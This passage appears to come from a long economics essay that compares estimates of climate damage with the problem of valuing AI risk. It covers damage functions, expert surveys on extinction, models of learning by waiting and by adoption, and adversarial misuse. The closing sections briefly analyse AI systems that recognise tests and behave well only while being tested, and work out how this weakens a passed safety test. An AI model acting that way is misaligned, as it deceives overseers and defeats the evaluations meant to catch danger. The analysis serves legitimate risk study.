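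Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that their scaling assumes the relationship holds for warming larger than any swing in the data and for warming that people anticipate. Their results imply that the world would be more than 20% richer today without the warming since 1960. This is hard to check because the loss would have built up slowly amid ordinary fluctuations in growth. The estimate nevertheless passed peer review, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2026.

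| Source | Method | Social cost of carbon per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | DICE, discount rate 4.5% at first, then falling | $66 |
| Barrage and Nordhaus | DICE, discount rate 2% | $176 |
| Rennert and colleagues | GIVE model, discount rate 2% | $185 (5–95% range $44 to $413) |
| Bilal and Känzig | Local temperature | $149 (not statistically significant) |
| Bilal and Känzig | Global temperature | Over $1,200 (95% interval $399 to $2,015) |

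Another very high estimate has been retracted. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) reported in *Nature* that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows withdrawn papers, describes two criticisms that led them to retract the paper in December 2025. One group of critics found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan and showed that without that country the projected losses were close to those in earlier work. Christof Schötz, also at PIK, argued that the paper treated regions with linked economies as independent and so greatly understated its uncertainty.

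The PIK researchers' revised analysis lowers the estimated income loss after 26 years from 19% to 17%, with a wider margin of error. Schötz says the revision doesn't resolve his objection. The researchers planned to submit the new version for peer review, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), but no journal appears to have published it. The NGFS, a network of central banks, had already used the original analysis for the damage function in its long-term climate scenarios and has had to warn users about the retraction.

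Some researchers doubt that this kind of evidence can ever give a reliable answer. Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026) tested more than 700 climate variables on data that their models had not seen, and found that common predictors such as average temperature had little predictive power. Curtin and Burgess, in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that the problem is irreducible, because the effect of climate varies between places and changes as people get richer and adapt. Other researchers still produce estimates. *Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming* (Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues, 2026) finds that warming of 0.01°C a year above the historical norm slows annual growth by 0.05 percentage points. Over a century, that would add up to 1°C of warming and a loss of roughly 5% of output, which is more than most earlier studies imply but much less than Bilal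 and Känzig's figure.

Before most of this work appeared, Pindyck called damage functions "essentially just arbitrary", with no basis in theory and little in evidence. He argued that the data are about weather, while damage functions are about climate, to which farmers and firms can adapt. Past temperature changes are also much smaller than the 4°C or more that people worry about.

More than half of the DICE curve's value at 3°C comes from published studies, so an arbitrary number would not do as well. But the estimates in those studies vary so widely that the choice among them largely determines the result. The EDHEC Climate Institute calculates that Bilal and Känzig's results imply a 45% loss of world output at 3°C, about fourteen times the DICE figure.

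*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2024) models a planner who distrusts every part of the model, including the damages. The planner cuts emissions immediately and spends heavily on clean energy research. Uncertainty about when that research will succeed affects the decision more than uncertainty about damages. The model is highly simplified, but it shows that a planner who knows which action reduces the harm can decide without a precise damage function.

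### What AI lacks

The damage function is the weakest step in estimating climate harm, and at this step AI differs from climate only in degree. Both require people to extrapolate from small effects to large ones. The two differ much more at the earlier steps. Nordhaus and Bilal disagree about what 3°C of warming would cost, but they can agree on how many tons the world emitted last year and roughly how much warming those tons will cause.

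AI has no equivalent of the ton of carbon dioxide. The computing power used to train a model is easy to count, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than a set amount carry "systemic risk". But developers need less computing power each year to reach the same level of ability, so a fixed amount does not correspond to a fixed level of danger. METR's time horizons, which measure how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person, follow ability more closely. Even if such tests can be trusted, a longer time horizon could mean more cyberattacks, better defenses or both, depending on who uses the model.

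Tons of carbon dioxide also add up, while equally capable open-weight models largely duplicate one another. Marginal damage, the harm from one more unit, is therefore clearly defined for carbon dioxide but not for AI models.

The historical record of AI harm is also thin. Bilal and Känzig could use temperature and output data going back to 1860. AI has already caused harm, but no AI accident or attack has cost close to 1% of world output, and no record can ever include human extinction. Small incidents are little help in estimating the damage from large ones unless both have the same causes, and a system that escapes human control may do harm quite differently from a chatbot that gives bad advice.

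### Surveys, forecasts and risk models

Researchers have tried to fill this gap by asking people for probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in late 2023. They questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The averages were about three times as high, because a minority gave very large probabilities.

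The answers depended on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked another group for the chance that people would be unable to control AI systems and that this would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way the outcome could happen, so the chance of it happening that way cannot be higher than the chance of it happening at all. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Many respondents evidently had no settled estimate.

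Forecasting tournaments give people more time and a reason to defend their numbers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, brought together 89 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, and 80 experts on various global risks. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the same date, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap between the groups.

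Rosenberg and colleagues then recruited a smaller group for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical, and had them look for the reasons they disagreed. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The higher figure is more than 160 times the lower one, while the highest social cost of carbon in the table above is about 18 times the lowest.

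A good forecasting record may not help much with this question. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is only a modest reason to doubt their low estimates of risk, since faster progress does not by itself imply catastrophe.

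Questions about one kind of harm are easier to connect to policy. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

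These figures are about as close as AI research has come to a damage function. They give two points on a curve relating a measurable capability to a measurable harm, and an estimate of what restraint would achieve. Taken at face value, the extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, and far more if the typical epidemic killed millions. But both points are expert opinion, and most of the experts expected the capability to arrive after 2030. Tests suggested that a model had reached it by the spring of 2025, before the study came out.

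Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) extend this idea in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by building nine models of different cyberattacks, each divided into steps. Experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how a given score on two public hacking tests would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. A simulation combined the estimates and their uncertainty into an expected loss.

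This method resembles the climate chain, with a test score in place of a ton of emissions. It improves on a survey about extinction because critics can dispute one step at a time, and insurers and security firms have data on some steps. But people still have to judge how much harm a given score implies. The method also works only for harms whose steps are known in advance, which excludes much of what worries the people who give the highest probabilities of extinction.

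### When the worst cases dominate

An average estimate of damage may miss the main problem, the small probability of an extreme loss (tail risk). Pindyck illustrates this with another invented damage function, in which warming of 2°C, 4°C and 8°C costs 4%, 14% and 40% of GDP. He compares a certain 2°C with an even chance of 4°C and a one-in-four chance of 8°C, with no warming otherwise. The average warming is 2°C in all three cases, but the expected loss rises from 4% to 7% to 10% of GDP.

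Climate physics makes such a tail plausible. Warming causes further warming, for example by melting ice that reflects sunlight. If *f* is the strength of these feedbacks, they multiply the initial warming by 1/(1 − *f*). In an example with deliberately strong feedbacks, Pindyck sets *f* at 0.95, which multiplies the warming by 20. If *f* is really 0.92, the multiple is 12.5, but if it is 0.98, the multiple is 50. Underestimating *f* therefore causes a much larger error in predicted warming than overestimating it by the same amount.

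Martin Weitzman drew a radical conclusion from this kind of uncertainty in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar becomes worth 100 times as much to someone whose income falls to a tenth of its previous level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

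Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that climate change cuts incomes to a tenth, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it cuts them to a hundredth, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a thousandth, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value of an extra dollar in the future (100/100, then 10,000/10,000, and so on). The sum grows without limit, so society should give up almost everything now to make the future slightly safer. If the probabilities fell much faster, the later terms would shrink and the sum would be finite.

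A distribution has a "fat tail" if probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. The tail in Weitzman's model is fatter than in this example because people have to use limited data to estimate how much outcomes vary. The sum then grows without limit at any positive level of risk aversion. Weitzman proposed a cap based on the value people place on survival, rather than spending everything on abatement, and warned that the results of a cost-benefit analysis would depend heavily on where the analyst set the cap.

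Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only under special conditions. It requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as income approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend almost any amount to remove a tiny risk of an asteroid strike, which no society does. He also argued that people can learn and change course before the worst happens.

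Pindyck similarly pointed out in 2011 that once the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, the sum is finite even with a fat tail, and that a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more abatement than a fat-tailed one. In the example above, a limit of 10,000 brings the sum to about 2. A limit of 1,000,000 brings it to about 3, and each further hundredfold increase adds about 1. Nordhaus and Pindyck therefore avoid the infinite sum, but Weitzman's practical point still holds, because the answer depends on a number nobody can measure.

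Weitzman's theorem is a poor fit for human extinction because it concerns the value of an extra dollar to people in a ruined future, and after extinction there is nobody to receive the dollar. The question is then how much to pay to make extinction less likely, which depends on how much the probability falls and how bad extinction would be, not on the shape of the tail.

Both numbers are open to dispute. Suppose restraint costs 6% of one year's world output and extinction counts as the loss of one year's output. Restraint is then worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 6 percentage points. The skeptics (0.12%), the superforecasters (0.38%) and the median surveyed researcher (5%) all put the entire risk below that, so only the worried group (20%) could support it. If extinction instead counts as the loss of fifty years' output, a reduction of 0.12 percentage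 points is enough. The superforecasters could then support restraint that removed a third of the risk, and the skeptics would break even if it removed all of it.

### When the gains have a fat tail too

Climate economists can ignore extreme gains, because burning more coal will not make the world ten times richer. Some people expect AI to make it at least that much richer. If the gains from AI also have a fat tail, restraint could prevent an extremely good outcome as well as an extremely bad one.

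The balance then depends on risk aversion. The table applies the probabilities from the example above in both directions, so AI has a 1 in 100 chance of multiplying incomes by ten and the same chance of dividing them by ten, and so on for factors of a hundred and a thousand. It gives the expected gain and loss in welfare, as a percentage of what today's income would be worth if every dollar counted the same.

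| Relative risk aversion | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 10.1% |

With no risk aversion, the gains are worth eleven times as much as the losses, but with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 that ratio is reversed. At 2, gaining unlimited wealth would be worth only as much as avoiding the loss of half one's income. Pindyck puts society's coefficient between 2 and 5, so by his figures the bad tail should outweigh the good tail even if both are equally fat.

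This conclusion depends on treating the gains as extra income. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but an extra decade of good health may be worth nearly as much as the decade before it. If AI's main benefit is longer and healthier lives, the value of further gains may fall more slowly than in the calculation. And if neither gains nor losses have an upper limit, both expected values can be infinite. The difference between them is then undefined, so a fat tail no longer supports either restraint or development.

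## What waiting teaches: learning about climate and learning about AI

If AI could make the world either much richer or much poorer, a planner might prefer to wait for better evidence before deciding. Waiting has a quasi-option value only if that evidence arrives during the wait. Climate scientists get another year of temperature records whatever governments decide, so they learn by waiting. But some evidence about a technology arrives only as people use it, so a planner who forbids the technology misses this learning by adoption. Economists have modeled AI under each assumption and reached conflicting conclusions about how fast to adopt it.

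### How fast climate scientists learn

In 1979 the Charney Report, an early American assessment, put climate sensitivity between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity* points out that the IPCC's fifth report still gave the same range more than thirty years later. The IPCC halved the range only in 2021, 42 years after the Charney Report. According to Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, the IPCC then considered sensitivity much better known than before. The result is still in dispute. Lewis (2025), in a comment on their article, defends an earlier study that found a narrower range and a substantially lower sensitivity.

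This improvement came from combining several kinds of evidence, not from time alone. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, explain that the IPCC used temperature records, climate models and evidence about ancient climates. The temperature records helped rule out low values but did little to rule out high ones. It is hard to tell how much warming carbon dioxide has caused, because weather varies randomly from year to year and particles from air pollution cool the planet by an uncertain amount.

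Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, modeled a planner who revises beliefs about the climate as new temperature data come in. Learning took about 90 years. The unknown quantity in their model was the ocean's heat capacity, but later work on climate sensitivity gave similar results. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, found that a planner needs 50 to 100 years to rule out values only 5% away from the true one.

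A planner can make good decisions with much less precision than that. Kelly and Tan also found that it takes about 17 years on average to rule out extreme values, which they define as more than 1.5°C above the current best estimate. This matters for policy because extreme values are the main reason to cut emissions as insurance. In their model, uncertainty lowers today's best level of emissions by 38% if the planner will never learn more, but by only 19% if the planner will learn more, so the prospect of learning removes about half of the extra abatement.

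Learning is slowest when climate sensitivity is high. Bauer and colleagues simulated future observations and found that if the true sensitivity is 3°C, thirty more years of data narrow the range of estimates by 42%. If it is about 5°C, the range is still 2.9°C wide at the end of the century. This is because the upper ocean adjusts to warming in about ten years, while the deep ocean takes about two hundred. When sensitivity is high, more of the eventual warming depends on the deep ocean, and little of that part appears this century. Kelly and Tan probably found faster learning because their model has a single temperature equation with one unknown parameter.

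Planners can learn some of what they need to know sooner. In the 3°C case, thirty years of data narrow the uncertainty range for warming in 2100 from 1.6°C to about 0.5°C, because warming this century depends mostly on the upper ocean. These estimates are optimistic, since Bauer and colleagues fitted their model to observations generated by that same model. But they suggest that a government could learn within a few decades how much warming to expect this century, while remaining unsure about later centuries.

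Climate learning depends slightly on emissions, because more carbon dioxide produces a clearer signal. But cleaner air also makes the signal clearer, and a planner who cuts emissions still receives the new data. Solar geoengineering, which cools the planet directly (for example, by reflecting sunlight), is different. *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation* (Kelly, Heutel and colleagues, 2021) treats its effectiveness as uncertain and assumes that using it changes what people learn. So even in climate policy, how information arrives depends on the decision.

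### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study learning by waiting in the case of AI. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. A disaster damages every sector using the technology, in proportion to the technology's productivity. The planner then wants those sectors to switch back, but some cannot.

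The planner begins with a probability *µ* that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it arrives at a constant rate *λ*, however many sectors use the technology. Every year without a disaster is therefore mildly good news, and by Bayes' rule *µ* changes at the rate

−*λµ*(1 − *µ*).

A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That expected loss is *µ* × *λ* × *η* × *K*, where *η* is the probability that the sector gets stuck and *K* is the present value of what it loses if it does. This loss is the output of the old technology, plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces.

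Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey they cite, to include lesser disasters as well. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old and new technologies start out equally productive. The old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%, based on a McKinsey forecast of what automation could add to growth. The discount rate is 4%.

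With these numbers, full adoption should take about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. The table shows their rule applied at ten-year intervals, assuming no disaster has happened.

| Year | Probability that a disaster is still to come | Sectors using the technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using the technology, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
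| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Learning has a much larger effect here than in Pindyck's climate example, where it hardly changed the case for early abatement. If the planner's probability stayed at 20%, only about 1% of sectors would have switched by year 40 in the slower case, instead of 78%. Learning matters more here because a sector can make the same choice later with better information, as the planner in the valley example could.

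Part of the delay arises because the new technology starts with no advantage over the old one, not because of learning. Switching in the early years gains almost nothing, so even a small risk rules it out. A technology that was much better at the start would spread sooner.

### Why faster growth can slow adoption

Faster growth makes the new technology more attractive and brings the first switches forward from about year 18 to year 9. But it also makes getting stuck more harmful, because the damage grows with productivity. The present value of a loss that grows forever is the first year's loss divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. Raising growth from 2.6% to 3.8% narrows that gap from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, which increases the present value from about 71 times the first year's loss to 500 times.

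For example, a sector in year 40 might produce 1 unit a year with the old technology and face a possible disaster that would do damage worth three times the new technology's output. In the slower case, switching gains 0.27 units a year against an expected loss of 0.19, so the sector should switch. In the faster case, it gains 1.05 but the expected loss is 1.72, so the sector should wait. Acemoglu and Lensman add that when growth is fast, most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

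This result is sensitive to the discount rate. If we raise only this rate, from 4% to 5%, full adoption takes about 36 years with slower growth and 32 with faster growth, so faster growth no longer delays it. The two cases take equally long at a discount rate of about 4.5%, and economists commonly disagree about discount rates by more than half a point. The difference between 40 and 60 years therefore comes from a growth rate almost as high as the discount rate.

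The result also requires damage that grows with productivity. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman show that if the damage is a fixed amount, faster growth speeds up adoption, and both cases reach full adoption much sooner. They consider growing damage more realistic for AI because, for example, a model that writes better can also produce better disinformation. But some harms, such as the harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice, might shrink as the model improves.

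Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the new technology's output. The case for slowing a rapidly improving technology therefore applies to its most dangerous uses. Firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology sooner than the planner would. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes and temporary bans to correct this.

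### Gans's model of learning by adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns at the same rate whether or not any sector uses the technology. They assume this for simplicity, but also argue that people can recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows how the advice changes when people can learn only by using AI.

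His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period, and with probability *µ* it also does damage *d*. The planner chooses what share *x* of possible uses to allow in the first period. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability *x*, so allowing 30% of uses gives a 30% chance of detecting the harm. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that AI is safe.

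Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the planner discounts the second period by a factor of 0.9. Adoption has a net value of 1 − 4*µ* in each period, so without learning it is worthwhile only if *µ* is below 25%.

Now suppose the planner can learn and can also reverse adoption. Full adoption yields 1 − 4*µ* in the first period and reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is harmless, which has probability 1 − *µ*, the planner continues and gains another 0.9. If it is harmful, the planner stops and gets nothing more. The total is

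1.9 − 4.9*µ*,

which is positive when *µ* is below about 39%. Not adopting yields zero, so above 39% the planner should never start. Partial adoption is never best in this case. Either the evidence from adoption is worth having, and more adoption gives more of it, or the planner is better off without AI.

When *µ* is between 25% and 39%, the planner should adopt AI to learn whether it is harmful, even though the first period will lose money on average. At 30%, for instance, the expected first-period loss is 0.2, but the chance to continue if AI proves harmless is worth 0.63.

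If adoption is irreversible, whatever share the planner allows in the first period must stay in use in the second. Suppose the planner expands to full adoption if no harm appears. The total payoff is then

0.9(1 − 4*µ*) + (1 − 1.3*µ*)*x* − 2.7*µx*².

The first part is the value of waiting and then adopting with no new information. The second adds the first-period payoff and the benefit of being able to stop expanding if harm appears. The third is the loss from being stuck with the uses already allowed. This loss rises with the square of *x* because a larger rollout is more likely to reveal harm and leaves more uses in place afterwards.

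The payoff is highest when *x* = (1 − 1.3*µ*)/(5.4*µ*), or at full adoption if that expression is greater than 1. Full adoption is therefore best when *µ* is below about 15%. Above that, the best share falls to 50% at *µ* = 25% and to 41% at *µ* = 29%, where the payoff reaches zero. If *µ* is any higher, the planner should not adopt AI at all.

Gans's January 2024 draft gives different cutoffs, apparently by mistake. In the reversible case, its formula has *d* − *δb* in the denominator (*δ* is the discount factor) where the payoff requires *d* + *δb*. This raises the cutoff in the example from 39% to 61%, a probability at which adoption would lose 1.1 on average. In the irreversible case, the draft omits the comparison with never adopting, so its upper limit for partial adoption is 33%. At 30%, even the best partial rollout loses about 0.07. The corrections narrow the range in which adoption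 is worthwhile but don't change the main argument. Gans's published version (2025) also concludes that learning by adoption generally favors faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

To compare these results with lab learning, suppose in the same example that adoption is irreversible and that a lab finds half of all harms before the second period without anyone using the technology. The table shows how much adoption the planner should allow in the first period.

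| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by adoption, reversible | Learning by adoption, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% | None until the lab reports |
| 27% | None | Full | 45% | None until the lab reports |
| 35% | None | Full | None | None until the lab reports |
| 45% | None | None | None | None |

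When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning from use makes an optimistic planner, at a harm probability of 20%, more careful, and leads a pessimistic planner, at 27%, to try a limited rollout. The prospect of learning in the lab favors waiting in both cases. At 35%, a planner who can learn only from use would never adopt AI, but one who can learn in the lab would eventually adopt it if the lab finds no evidence of harm.

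The example gives the two periods almost equal weight, which understates how much the years after an early trial matter. If a one-year rollout comes before decades of use, the second period might count 20 times as much as the first. Reversible adoption is then worthwhile up to a harm probability of 88%, because a year of losses is small compared with decades of benefits. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is worthwhile only below 1.6%, and partial adoption up to about 31%. A longer second period therefore makes the advice depend more on whether people can actually stop using AI.

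### Which harms can people learn about without using AI?

Both models include only one kind of harm from AI, but people learn about different harms in different ways. A lab can measure whether an AI model helps with hacking or virology before anyone outside the lab uses it. Those harms depend mainly on what the AI model can do, which a skilled tester can find out. The tests don't measure how many people would misuse it or how much damage they would do.

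Labs are less useful when the harm depends on how people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans contrasts these with drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the lab as in it. A school experiment might show that AI makes homework harder to grade, but it would probably not show whether students lose motivation over several years or whether personalized teaching makes up for that.

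Experiments on workers have a similar limitation. Imas points out in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that these experiments usually assign people to use AI on a well-defined task. This gives a clean measure of what AI does for those who use it. In an ordinary workplace, people decide whether to use AI, how much to use it and how long to spend learning it, so the economic effects may be quite different.

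Harms that people can discover only through use are often hard to reverse as well. Acemoglu and Lensman's own example of irreversibility is the use of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to undo even if it turns out to harm learning. The irreversible version of Gans's model fits harms of this kind better than Acemoglu and Lensman's model does. That version supports letting some schools use AI and watching the results, unless harm is very unlikely or quite likely.

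Neither version of Gans's model fits open-weight AI well. His planner controls how many people use the technology, but once a model's weights are published, nobody can hold its use at 10% while waiting for evidence. Testing before release is therefore worth more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

For extinction or a permanent loss of control, learning by adoption may be worth nothing, because the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself. Gans mostly sets such risks aside. Entering a very large damage into his model would be misleading, because the model assumes that the planner survives the first period and can then stop. Even on that assumption, if the damage were 1,000 times the benefit, learning would raise the acceptable probability of harm in the reversible case only from 0.1% to 0.19%.

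The kind of restraint also affects how much people learn. Researchers can keep testing a finished model if a government only delays its use, but if the government stops developers from training the model, researchers can study only weaker models and theory. A pause in training may still be justified because it prevents the danger, but it is a poor way to learn about systems that do not yet exist.

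A single country can sometimes wait and learn from adoption elsewhere. Gans notes that this tends to produce too little learning overall, because the countries that take the risk share the information with everyone. To the country that waits, learning by adoption looks like learning by waiting, but the world learns only because some country adopted.

### What small trials can miss

Small trials are a compromise that produces some real-world evidence while limiting the harm. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators first decide whether an AI system needs a trial, and then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

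How much we can learn from a small trial depends on what causes the harm. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 1,000, however many others use it. A trial with 3,000 users has a 95% chance of including at least one such case. In Gans's model, a trial covering 1% of possible uses has only a 1% chance of detecting harm. His assumption is too pessimistic for harms like the chatbot's, which affect users one at a time.

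Small trials can miss harms that appear only above some level of use. If one bank uses an AI system to trade, its mistakes may have little effect on the market. If most banks use the same system, they may all sell at once and cause a crash. A trial at one bank, or separate trials at ten small banks, could run for years without revealing this. Simulations might help, but only if their designers already suspect the problem. Other harms depend more on time than on scale, such as the gradual loss of skills in a hospital that relies on AI for diagnosis.

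Rising capability is a further problem because each trial tests a particular model. If the trend in METR's data continues, much more capable models will be available by the time a year-long trial ends. The results will still apply to the tested model, but they will apply to its successors only if those are dangerous in the same ways. For example, testing a model that cannot carry out a long cyberattack on its own provides little evidence about one that can. The evidence would be even weaker if the successors behaved well only when they detected a test.

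Rising capability also limits what the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can learn by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that the technology is safe, even though the technology keeps improving. If a disaster becomes possible only once AI reaches some higher level of capability, the years before then are not evidence of safety, and the planner's probability should stay at 20%. In that case, at the slower growth rate, only about 1% of sectors should have adopted the technology after 40 years, unless researchers have found another way to learn whether it is safe.

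## Risks that respond: hostile users and AI systems that act

Some of the dangers of AI react to attempts to control or test for them, whereas carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way regardless of climate policy or forecasts of warming. A criminal who finds one AI model well guarded can switch to another, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

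These examples involve different kinds of risk. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI model to do harm. In misaligned action, an AI system does something harmful that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Misuse makes the probability of harm depend on the policy, because attackers look for gaps in it. Misaligned action can also distort the evidence used to estimate that probability, because the system being tested can influence the result.

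### When policy changes the odds

In Pindyck's climate example, where the chance of the bad state is fixed at 50% and no early carbon dissipates, early abatement gains 7.9% of GDP and costs 6%. Suppose acting early also changed that chance. If it gave defenders time to prepare and lowered the chance to 40%, the gain would rise to 9.5%, which would justify even the higher cost of 8%. But if it shifted development to less careful developers and raised the chance above 61%, the gain would fall below 6% and waiting would be better.

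Terrorism researchers have argued about this problem for years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. The method multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that terrorists, unlike reactors, study the defenses before they act.

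Suppose analysts rank five attacks by likelihood and an attacker sees the list. The attacker might avoid the top two, because the defenders are ready for them, and the bottom two, because they are too difficult. The attacks the analysts thought most likely would then not happen. A less confident attacker might choose the attack the analysts thought most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would prove correct.

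Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 under one plan, or to 200,000 under either plan. The attacker only wants to succeed, so should choose B. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 480,000.

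Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. In the 40% of cases where B would fail, the attacker switches to A. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives, but protecting against both now saves more, at 576,000. The defender's original probabilities were correct but led to the wrong decision, because the attacker knew more by the time of the attack.

The mistake is worse if the attacker also reacts to the defenses. If B were heavily defended, an attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible would choose A, even without any research. The expected death toll would then be 300,000, five times the 60,000 the defender had planned for.

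Brown and Cox suggest that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat because they abandon plans that would fail. In their example, an attacker who cannot research the two plans always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. With research, the attacker attacks only 72% of the time, but every attack succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. An AI model that helped attackers check their plans could therefore increase the harm even as the number of attacks fell.

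Past data can mislead too. Brown and Cox imagine records in which attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B only 11%, even though B worked about twice as often as A for both skilled and unskilled attackers. A had the higher overall rate because skilled attackers had mostly chosen A and unskilled attackers B. If the defender blocked A because it looked like the weak point, and everyone switched to B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. Records of AI misuse have the same limitation, since they cover only the models and methods that attackers have chosen so far.

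Barry Ezell, who had defended the official method, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the attacker has. Other researchers looked for ways to model the attacker's choice. Merrick and Parnell (2011) compared methods that treat that choice as a random event with methods that treat it as a decision, using the example of screening shipping containers for radioactive material.

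Brown and Cox's solution is to hedge. The defender considers every set of probabilities that the attacker's research might produce, and picks the defense with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the example with plans A and B, protecting against both plans keeps the expected loss to at most 144,000 deaths, whatever the attacker can find out. If the defender concentrates on B, the expected loss could be as high as 342,000.

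Hedging against AI misuse means preferring measures that work against many plans, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, to measures that block one model or one method. It also means judging safeguards by what a determined attacker could do to them. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training might undo the effect. If so, testing only the released model would overstate the protection against someone able to retrain it.

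### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Its developers give it a test that safe systems always pass and dangerous ones pass half the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous, and 50 of those would pass along with all 900 safe ones. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous therefore falls to 50 in 950, or 5.3%.

If dangerous systems usually recognize the test and behave well during it, they might pass 95% of the time. Then 95 of the 995 systems that pass are dangerous, and the estimate falls only to 9.5%. In general, if *p* is the initial probability of danger and *q* is the chance that a dangerous system passes, the probability after a pass is

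*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

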